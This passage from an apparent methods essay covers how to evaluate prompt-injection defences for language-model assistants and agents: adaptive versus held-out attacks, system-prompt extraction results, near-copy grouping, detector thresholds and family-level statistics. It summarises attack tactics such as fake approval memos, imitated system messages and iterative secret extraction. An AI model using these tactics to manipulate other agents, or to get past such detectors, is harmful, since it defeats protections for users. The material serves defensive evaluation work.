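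The length of the test matters too. In April 2026, Deep, Emmons and colleagues tested nine configurations, including one with no defence, on a model with three secrets in its system prompt (*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*). Their attacker sent ten messages per round and used the responses to plan the next round. Some of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells this kind of testing.

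After 25 rounds, only the undefended model had disclosed everything. In longer runs, all five defences that relied on the model following instructions or on screening its input leaked almost everything, the first at round 39 and the last at round 277. The last one, which repeats the security rules at both ends of the prompt, had leaked only fragments in the first 25 rounds. Leaks tended to jump from almost nothing to nearly everything in one round, so the early rounds gave little warning.

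The two configurations with an output filter leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. The filter blocks any response that contains text from the system prompt, and the scoring detects leaks by looking for much the same text, so a response that gets past the filter will almost never be counted as a leak. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that both checks would miss a secret disclosed in altered form. Such a filter also needs a list of what to look for, as does Khan and P's check that deletes option names.

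The paper's claim that every defence relying on the model eventually broke also needs qualifying. When the researchers combined all the defences except the output filter, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, but the worst leak scored only 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### When the search fails

The result of an adaptive test depends on the attacker as well as the defence. PIGuard blocked all of AgentDojo's fixed attacks on an agent running on GPT-4o-mini. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) raised attack success to 28.0% with a small search that used only whether each attempt worked. Nasr and colleagues reached 71% with a larger budget, access to PIGuard's score and a different underlying model. On a third model, *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports attack success of up to 50.0% for a group of defences that includes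 PIGuard. Each of these figures is only a lower limit on attack success in the worst case.

Attacks optimised against a defence sometimes succeed less often than attacks optimised against the undefended model. Shi, Lin and colleagues tested eight defences for Gemini 2.0 with three search methods and found this in 8 of the 24 combinations. They suspect that the defended model gave the search too little useful feedback. An attacker could still use the attacks built for the undefended model, so in these cases the adaptive result understates the risk.

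*RAISED* (2026), which proposes a fine-tuned defence, ran a published attack-search method against several models and defences. For most combinations, the search never found a successful attack to learn from. The paper concludes that a failed search "is not evidence of adaptive robustness" and limits its claims to fixed attacks.

A failed search for attacks is stronger evidence that a defence works when other adaptive attacks also fail. Progent, a defence that restricts which tool calls an agent may make, allowed 4.2% of standard attacks and 2.6% of adaptive ones in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026). The adaptive attack was a single hand-written template, so this result is weak evidence on its own. But Ma and colleagues' search also failed to get past Progent, although it raised attack success against four other defences that had stopped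 nearly all the fixed attacks on the same agent.

### The case for each kind of test

The argument for adaptive testing is that attackers choose their attacks. A defence with a low average attack success rate over 34 strings is still vulnerable if one of them works and the attacker can find it. A confidence interval around that average covers only further attacks drawn from the same source, and an attacker who learns from failures soon stops drawing from that source. Khan and P note similar evidence from image classifiers, where Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences that had already passed their developers' own adaptive tests. Nasr and colleagues therefore hold that an evaluation can never prove a defence robust and can at most show that serious attempts to break it failed.

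Recent models are still vulnerable to attackers who adapt. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, report that the latest Gemini models resist more than 99% of attacks reused from Gray Swan's public competition. Their own automated attacker still succeeded against every model they tested, including four versions of Gemini with outside protections switched off. The two results aren't directly comparable, because they also replaced harmful goals with harmless, unrelated actions, which a model has less reason to refuse. But resistance fell for all the models as the attacker became more capable, which the change of goals can't explain.

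This dependence on the attacker is also a reason to keep held-out tests. If a defence scores worse this year than last, the defence may have got worse or the attacker may have improved. Kurakin and colleagues say that hardly any published adaptive attacker can be rerun on a new model, because researchers withhold the code or the attacker model for fear of misuse. The one open attacker they could run had little success even against older models. Ma and colleagues call Nasr and colleagues' work a valuable stress test but neither reproducible nor scalable, since people often helped to write the attacks. A fixed set of held-out attacks takes few resources to run, and it tests every new version of a defence in the same way.

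Failing a held-out test also shows that a defence is weak in the worst case, because an adaptive attacker could send the same texts. If half the attacks from a new family get through, no extensive search for stronger attacks is needed. Passing is much weaker evidence about the worst case, as the Gemini retest showed.

Not every attacker adapts. Most of the injections that Khodayari and Acharya found on the web came from a few recurring templates, and Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors are useful against such unsophisticated attacks. For these attacks, an average over a fixed set is closer to the right measure, provided the set resembles those in circulation.

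Held-out tests can also show what a defence has learned, which the success rate of an adaptive attack seldom does. Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks succeeded 96% of the time against Meta-SecAlign, whose developers trained it on injections, and more than 95% of the time against two defences that only mark or repeat parts of the prompt. A reader couldn't tell from those rates which defence had learned to resist some forms of injection and which had no training. Khan and P's fixed attack families separate such cases. Their fine-tuned model stopped most new sentence attacks but few Unicode tricks, so a developer would know which weakness to work on next.

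## How to design the evaluation

Khan and P could tell which attacks their defences failed to stop, and partly why, because they fixed the attack families, goals and carrier texts before the first run. Anyone testing another defence has to make the same decisions in advance. The examples below reuse the email assistant and the supplier who wants Monday's notes.

### 1. Choose the property to hold out

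The evaluator first decides which property of the test attacks will be new to the defence. It could be the framing, the position, the encoding, the carrier format or the input channel. The channel matters most if the assistant is about to gain access to a calendar, for example, while the framing matters most if attackers have begun to imitate system messages.

An evaluation can easily hold out something other than attack structure, such as the scenario. AgentBeats Security Arena, a competition that ran in March and April 2026, set attacking agents against defending agents, all on the same open model. Teams practised on ten public scenarios, and the organisers scored them on 21 others, in which the defending agent might review expenses, restock a warehouse or answer support tickets. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) reports that attackers won 3,439 of the 17,584 held-out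 battles that counted.

The computing company Lambda, which organised the competition, sorted 1,433 winning attacks into ten clusters. According to Lambda's *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living*, four clusters contain 664 of these attacks (46%) and cover 14 of the 21 scenarios. Attacks in one of the four cite an invented memo and approval code, a tactic that worked on an agent that approves expenses and on one that reorders industrial supplies. Tuning a defence on fake approvals for expenses and testing it on fake approvals for supplies would therefore change the scenario while keeping a similar attack structure.

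The other six clusters are each concentrated in a single scenario, so holding out scenarios can also hold out some attack forms by accident. The post doesn't explain how Lambda formed the clusters or narrowed 3,439 wins to 1,433, so the 46% is a rough figure. It also doesn't report how many attack forms had already appeared in the practice scenarios.

### 2. Group the attacks and keep near-copies together

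Next, two people should independently label every attack by its structure, without knowing which attacks the defence stops. Any attack that combines a held-out structure with others also stays out of tuning.

Public collections also contain many near-copies, which can put almost the same text on both sides of the split. To find them, Goehausen and Sousa cut each text into overlapping five-character pieces. They divide the number of pieces two texts share by the total number of distinct pieces across both, and group the texts if the result is about 0.8 or more. For example, two injections that differ only in a file name might have 100 distinct pieces each and share 90. Together they have 110, and 90/110 is 0.82, so they go into one group. Goehausen and Sousa then merge groups that share a text and keep each resulting group on one side of the split.

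Goehausen and Sousa acknowledge that this method misses paraphrases, translations and encoded versions, so the structure labels have to cover those. They take their main scores from a split that ignores the groups and use the grouped split only as a check. The grouped score should be the main result in a test of generalisation.

*Deletion Is Not Substitution* (2026), a study of a filter for tool calls, also groups near-copies. It gives a second reason for doing so: counting them as independent makes the results look more precise than they are.

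Keeping every near-copy in a group is better than keeping only one, because near-copies can have different outcomes. About 9% of the successful attacks in Lambda's analysis have an almost identical version that failed. In one such pair, one version said "the main differences" where the other said "the difference". An evaluator who kept one version at random could record either a success or a failure, while averaging over the group uses both outcomes.

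### 3. Match the goals, carrier texts and harmless inputs

The attacks used for tuning and the held-out attacks should have the same goals and the same kinds of carrier text. For the email assistant, the evaluator could take ten goals and 40 emails, and write an attack with each structure for every goal. Half the emails would go into tuning and half into the test, so that the defence can't succeed by recognising an email it was tuned on.

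Each test email should also appear without an injection. Some harmless emails should share the layout of the held-out attacks. For example, if the held-out family imitates system messages, the harmless set should include genuine automated notices. Otherwise, a detector that flags everything resembling a system message would catch the whole family, and the test would not reveal its false positives.

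### 4. Freeze the defence and the scoring

Before opening the held-out set, the evaluator records the final weights, rules, judge prompt and threshold, for instance with a hash, as Khan and P did for their sanitiser. Held-out data can influence a defence through feature design and model selection as well as training, so Akinrele and Gowda kept their three new test sets out of all three.

The rule for counting a successful attack should also be fixed before the results are known, because an evaluator who chooses it afterwards could pick the one that favours a particular model. In a controlled test with 315 battles per model, Jain and colleagues counted 25 successful attacks against Claude Opus 4.6 and 30 against GPT-5.4. A broader rule, which counted forbidden text anywhere in the output, gave 48 and 34, reversing the models' ranking. The broader rule catches leaks outside the expected field,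 but it also counts refusals that repeat the attacker's text.

Mistakes in a test often show up only after a first run. Biswas discarded three versions of an indirect-injection test. The first scored instructions without a surrounding document, the second used a detector that flagged nearly every unfamiliar document, and the third counted harmless tasks, such as recommending a book, as attacks. These were good reasons, and Biswas reports them openly. But for the last correction, Biswas removed whole categories after inspecting the scores, and the final results come from the same dataset. Finding such problems on families that will not count in the final test is safer.

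### 5. Rotate the families and keep one set unopened

With five attack families, the developer can tune the defence five times, leaving out a different family each time, to see whether a good or bad result depends on one family. This works well for trained detectors but poorly for handwritten rules and judge prompts. A developer can't forget an attack they have already seen, so each version would need a different author.

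Repeating the training also matters, because a single run can give a misleading result. Akinrele and Gowda trained each detector on three samples of the same data. On the test set that pairs injections with NotInject, DeBERTa detected an average of 60% of injections at a 5% false-positive rate, with a standard deviation of 37 percentage points across the three runs.

Once developers use held-out results to choose between versions, those results become tuning data. Suppose a developer tests 20 equally good versions on 100 attacks each, and the true attack success rate is 30%. Each measured rate has a standard error of 4.6 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the lowest of the 20 measured rates will be about 21% on average, even though that version is no better than the others. The remedy is to test the chosen version once on attack families that nobody on the team has seen, preferably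 written by outsiders.

In AgentBeats, two of the 22 teams moved at least 13 places between the public and held-out rankings. According to Lambda, the team that fell had built an attacker that identified the scenario and chose a specialised attack for it, while the team that rose used general methods. This difference is a plausible explanation for the ranking changes, but two teams are little evidence.

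Jain and colleagues later used six of the 21 held-out scenarios to test a paragraph instructing the defending model to distrust late additions to its input. Attack success fell from 40.7% to 25.9%. The paragraph's example is a high-risk finding that a later addendum declares cleared. One of the six scenarios, a vendor security assessment, closely resembles this example, so the six scenarios are not clearly held out for this defence.

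### Other explanations of a gap

The gap and the transfer ratio measure how much protection is lost on held-out attacks, but several things besides memorisation can cause the loss.

| Other explanation | Control |
|---|---|
| The held-out attacks are harder | Run them on the undefended system, then retrain a copy of the defence with their families included |
| The threshold no longer fits | Report AUC, and detection at a fixed false-positive rate |
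| The carrier text changed | Change the carrier text alone and keep the attack |
| Extra training helped as such | Train another copy on the same number of unchanged examples |
| The defence refuses everything | Measure how many ordinary tasks the system completes |

Attack success rates without the defence are comparable only if the evaluator chose both groups of attacks by the same rule. Jain and colleagues took 62 attack sequences that had succeeded once and replayed each three times against the same model. The attacks succeeded again in 67.2% of trials, and in 11.8% of trials against other models. A held-out set made up of previously successful attacks will therefore have a high success rate on the model it came from, whatever the attacks' structure.

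A new attack form may also evade a detector because the attack no longer works. Biswas had a language model rewrite 91 injections as ordinary prose. Prompt-Guard-2's miss rate rose from 59.3% to 98.9%, but the share of injections that worked on a target model fell from 38.5% to 15.4%. Counting misses alone would have overstated the danger, so evaluators should also test whether the attacks work on the assistant.

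Changing the text around an injected instruction can alter that text's length, topic and coherence all at once. ProtectAI-v2 gave harmless-sounding injected instructions an average attack probability of 0.523 when they stood alone and 0.070 inside a document. To test whether length caused the drop, Biswas surrounded the same instructions with either a coherent document or meaningless padding. At 600 characters, the average was 0.007 in the document and 0.600 in the padding, so the drop came from the coherent text rather than from added length alone.

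Khan and P's fine-tuned control accounts for the effect of extra training. Goehausen and Sousa's control with shuffled labels is less useful because they shuffle the labels after the detector has made its predictions, which produces chance results for practically any detector. Retraining on shuffled labels, which their software supports, would test for leakage.

Task completion matters because a defence can block attacks by doing less of the user's ordinary work, as the fine-tuned defence SecOPD partly did on AgentDojo. The ordinary tasks should come from the same setting as the held-out attacks. In AgentBeats, the median team handled 96.6% of ordinary requests at the first attempt, but these requests came from the practice scenarios, so we can't tell from them whether a defending agent refused more often in the new scenarios.

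### Reading the results

With these controls in place, the pattern of drops in performance suggests what the defence has learned. Each row compares results with those on new attacks from the attack families used in tuning.

| Where protection drops | Likely explanation | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| On paraphrases | The defence relies on remembered strings or phrases | Put those phrases in harmless text |
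| On new families only | It relies on templates, or on cues that the tuned families share | Remove the suspected cue from tuned attacks that still work |
| On new formats only | It relies on the layout, position or length of the input | Put the same attack and the same harmless text in every format |
| Nowhere | It generalises to these structures, or all the families share a cue | Test families without that cue, then use an adaptive attacker |

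Performance can also drop on new formats for a mundane reason, such as an input that exceeds the detector's limit, so the injection is cut off. The last row is the easiest to overinterpret. For example, Khan and P's check that deletes option names also worked on new sentence attacks because those attacks named an option too.

### Thresholds on new data

A detector can rank new attacks above harmless text and still miss most of them because its threshold doesn't suit the new inputs. Biswas set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of 399 harmless standalone prompts, then applied it unchanged to documents containing injections. The harmful injections insert scams or misinformation, and the others only change how the assistant answers. The last column gives the miss rate after resetting the threshold to flag 1% of the harmless documents.

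| Detector | Injection | AUC | Missed, threshold unchanged | Harmless documents flagged | Missed, threshold reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-v2 | Harmful | 0.444 | 65.0% | 39.7% | 98.3% |
| ProtectAI-v2 | Changed answer | 0.424 | 69.3% | 39.7% | 99.3% |
| Prompt-Guard-2, larger | Harmful | 0.894 | 21.7% | 14.5% | 68.3% |
| Prompt-Guard-2, larger | Changed answer | 0.625 | 69.3% | 14.5% | 96.0% |
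| Prompt-Guard-2, smaller | Changed answer | 0.585 | 96.7% | 2.7% | 100% |
| Qwen judge | Harmful | 0.929 | 46.7% | 0.1% | |
| Qwen judge | Changed answer | 0.909 | 80.5% | 0.1% | |

A miss rate on new data means little without the false-positive rate on the same data. For example, the larger Prompt-Guard-2 missed 53.2% of attacks in standalone prompts and only 21.7% of harmful injections in documents, but it also flagged 14.5% of harmless documents instead of 1%. With the threshold reset to flag 1% of harmless documents, it missed 68.3% of the injections.

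ProtectAI-v2 flagged 39.7% of harmless documents but only 30.7% of those with an injection that changes the answer. Changing the threshold can't fix this, because harmless documents tend to get higher scores. The judge usually scored these attacks above harmless documents but still missed 80.5% of them, which Biswas attributes entirely to the threshold. The threshold is probably part of the reason, since the judge flagged only 0.1% of harmless documents and could have tolerated more false positives. However, Biswas reset the threshold only for the three classifiers, and the larger Prompt-Guard-2 still missed most harmful injections after the reset, despite a similar AUC.

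The harmless text used to set a detector's threshold can greatly change its measured miss rate. On the same harmful injections, the larger Prompt-Guard-2 missed 21.7% with a threshold set on the standalone prompts, 85.0% with one set on the harmless part of a jailbreak collection, and 100% with one set on NotInject.

An application might try to limit the damage by passing uncertain cases to a person, but this would not have helped much here, because the classifiers gave the attacks they missed an average attack probability of only about 0.001 to 0.007. Biswas expresses this as "severity", the average of one minus the attack probability over all misses, which was between 0.99 and 1.00 everywhere. Biswas acknowledges that these values are less striking than they sound. The thresholds were between 0.004 and 0.028, so every miss has a severity of at least 0.972 by definition.

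Biswas cites *Gate AI* for the method of using one fixed threshold. In that paper, Goehausen and Sousa apply one threshold to 12,111 prompts from 16 datasets. Overall, their detector catches 95.4% of attacks and flags 1.0% of harmless prompts, but the threshold suits some datasets better than others. On BIPIA, F1 is 80.2%, but a threshold picked for that dataset gives 91.9% with no false positives. On ilion-bench, a set of role-playing prompts, a separate threshold raises F1 from 74.6% to 83.6%, with 7.9% false positives. Goehausen and Sousa note that picking a threshold on the prompts used for scoring inflates the result.

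They also report that five training rounds produced thresholds of 0.20, 0.40, 0.50, 0.55 and 0.65, and describe these as tightly clustered. The thresholds are in fact widely spread, although F1 varies by only 0.2 points. F1 is not very sensitive to false alarms in this data. Moving from the strict threshold to 0.5 raises F1 from 97.4% to 98.7%, even though false positives rise from 1.0% to 4.2%. Because most of the prompts are attacks, a detector that flagged everything would have an F1 of about 84%. An evaluator should therefore report the false-positive rate separately.

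Khan and P found a smaller shift in their checks on whether to trust an answer. Thresholds set for a 5% false-alarm rate gave rates of 8% to 18% on a new task and other languages, with the check that deletes option names at the low end and the one that reverses the option order at the high end.

For a detector, the evaluator should report the AUC, then the detection and false-positive rates at the frozen threshold, then the detection rate with the threshold reset on the new harmless text. The last figure is a best case, since a deployed detector needs its threshold in advance. *Passing the Test You Trained On* acknowledges that its own figures at 1% false positives are best cases. Akinrele and Gowda's figures at low false-positive rates are too, because they come from each test set's own curve. A threshold set on harmless text from sources absent from training should fit new data better.

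### The number of families

Suppose the held-out set has five families of 100 attacks each. Attacks in one family tend to succeed or fail together, so 500 attacks carry less information than 500 independent ones. The within-family correlation, $\rho$, measures this tendency. It is 0 if outcomes within a family are no more alike than outcomes across families, and 1 if each family succeeds or fails as a block. With $m$ attacks per family and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is

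$$D = 1 + (m-1)\rho = 1 + 99 \times 0.2 = 20.8$$

and $500 / 20.8 \approx 24$. The 500 attacks carry about as much information as 24 independent ones. If 30% of attacks succeed, 500 independent attacks would give a 95% interval of about 4 points either way, and 24 give about 18. Even that is optimistic with five families, because five values are a poor guide to how much families differ. The usual correction for such a small number widens it to about 26 points.

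| Held-out set | Design effect | Equivalent independent attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 5 families of 100 | 20.8 | 24 |
| 5 families of 1,000 | 200.8 | 25 |
| 20 families of 25 | 5.8 | 86 |
| 50 families of 10 | 2.8 | 179 |

An evaluation with 500 attacks gives more than three times as much information if the attacks come from 20 families instead of five. Using ten times as many attacks from the same five families adds almost none.

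A correlation of 0.2 is a reasonable assumption. Dividing the variance of the families' success rates by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the average rate, gives an estimate of the correlation. For Khan and P's seven held-out families that aim for a particular option, the estimate is about 0.12 on v1. In a baseline run of AgentBeats with 50 battles per scenario, attacks succeeded more than 70% of the time in seven scenarios and less than 20% in nine, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.2 or more within scenarios. A defence that has memorised some families can raise the correlation further, because it stops nearly every attack in some families and few in others.

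Resampling by family accounts for this. Suppose the success rates in five families are 5%, 10%, 20%, 45% and 70%, with an average of 30%. The evaluator draws five families at random with replacement and keeps all the attacks in each family drawn. One draw might contain the 70% family twice, the 10% family not at all and the others once, for an average of 42%. After several thousand draws, the middle 95% of the averages runs from 10% to 53%. To get an interval for the transfer ratio, the evaluator redraws the tuned and held-out families separately and recalculates all four success rates each time. With so few families, the interval is still likely to be too narrow, so the evaluator should report the results for each family beside it.

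Many published intervals do not cover uncertainty about other attack forms. Khan and P, for example, resample test items but keep the attack families and templates fixed. Jain and colleagues resampled whole attack sequences in their replay test because they used each sequence in several trials. Their interval for the 67.2% success rate runs from 58.1% to 75.8%. Treating all 186 trials as independent would have narrowed it to about 60% to 74%.

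### A specimen results table

All figures in the table below are invented. They describe a detector for the email assistant that was tuned on five attack families. Its threshold was set for 1% false positives on harmless email, and the detector was then frozen. The brackets contain 95% intervals from resampling by family.

Paraphrases cause almost no loss, so the detector does not depend on exact phrases. Calendar entries cause some loss and raise false positives to 5%, so the threshold needs to be reset for that channel. The largest drop is on new attack families. The AUC also falls there, so a new threshold alone would not restore the lost protection. A copy of the detector that was also tuned on those families stops most new attacks from them, so the drop is unlikely to be explained by those attacks being harder to detect. The last set, opened once, gives a similar result with a wide interval.

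| Invented test | Families × attacks | Attack success without / with the detector | Transfer ratio | AUC | Harmless inputs flagged | Tasks completed without / with the detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned families, new attacks | 5 × 100 | 50% / 5% | | 0.99 | 1.0% | 81% / 80% |
| Paraphrases of tuned attacks | 5 × 100 | 48% / 6% | 0.97 (0.90–1.03) | 0.98 | 1.0% | 81% / 80% |
| Tuned families in calendar entries | 5 × 100 | 52% / 13% | 0.83 (0.70–0.94) | 0.95 | 5.0% | 79% / 75% |
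| Held-out families | 20 × 25 | 45% / 27% | 0.44 (0.26–0.62) | 0.84 | 3.0% | 80% / 78% |
| The same families, copy also tuned on them | 20 × 25 | 45% / 8% | 0.91 (0.82–0.98) | 0.98 | 2.0% | 80% / 78% |
| Last set, opened once | 10 × 50 | 46% / 29% | 0.41 (0.16–0.66) | 0.82 | 3.5% | 80% / 77% |
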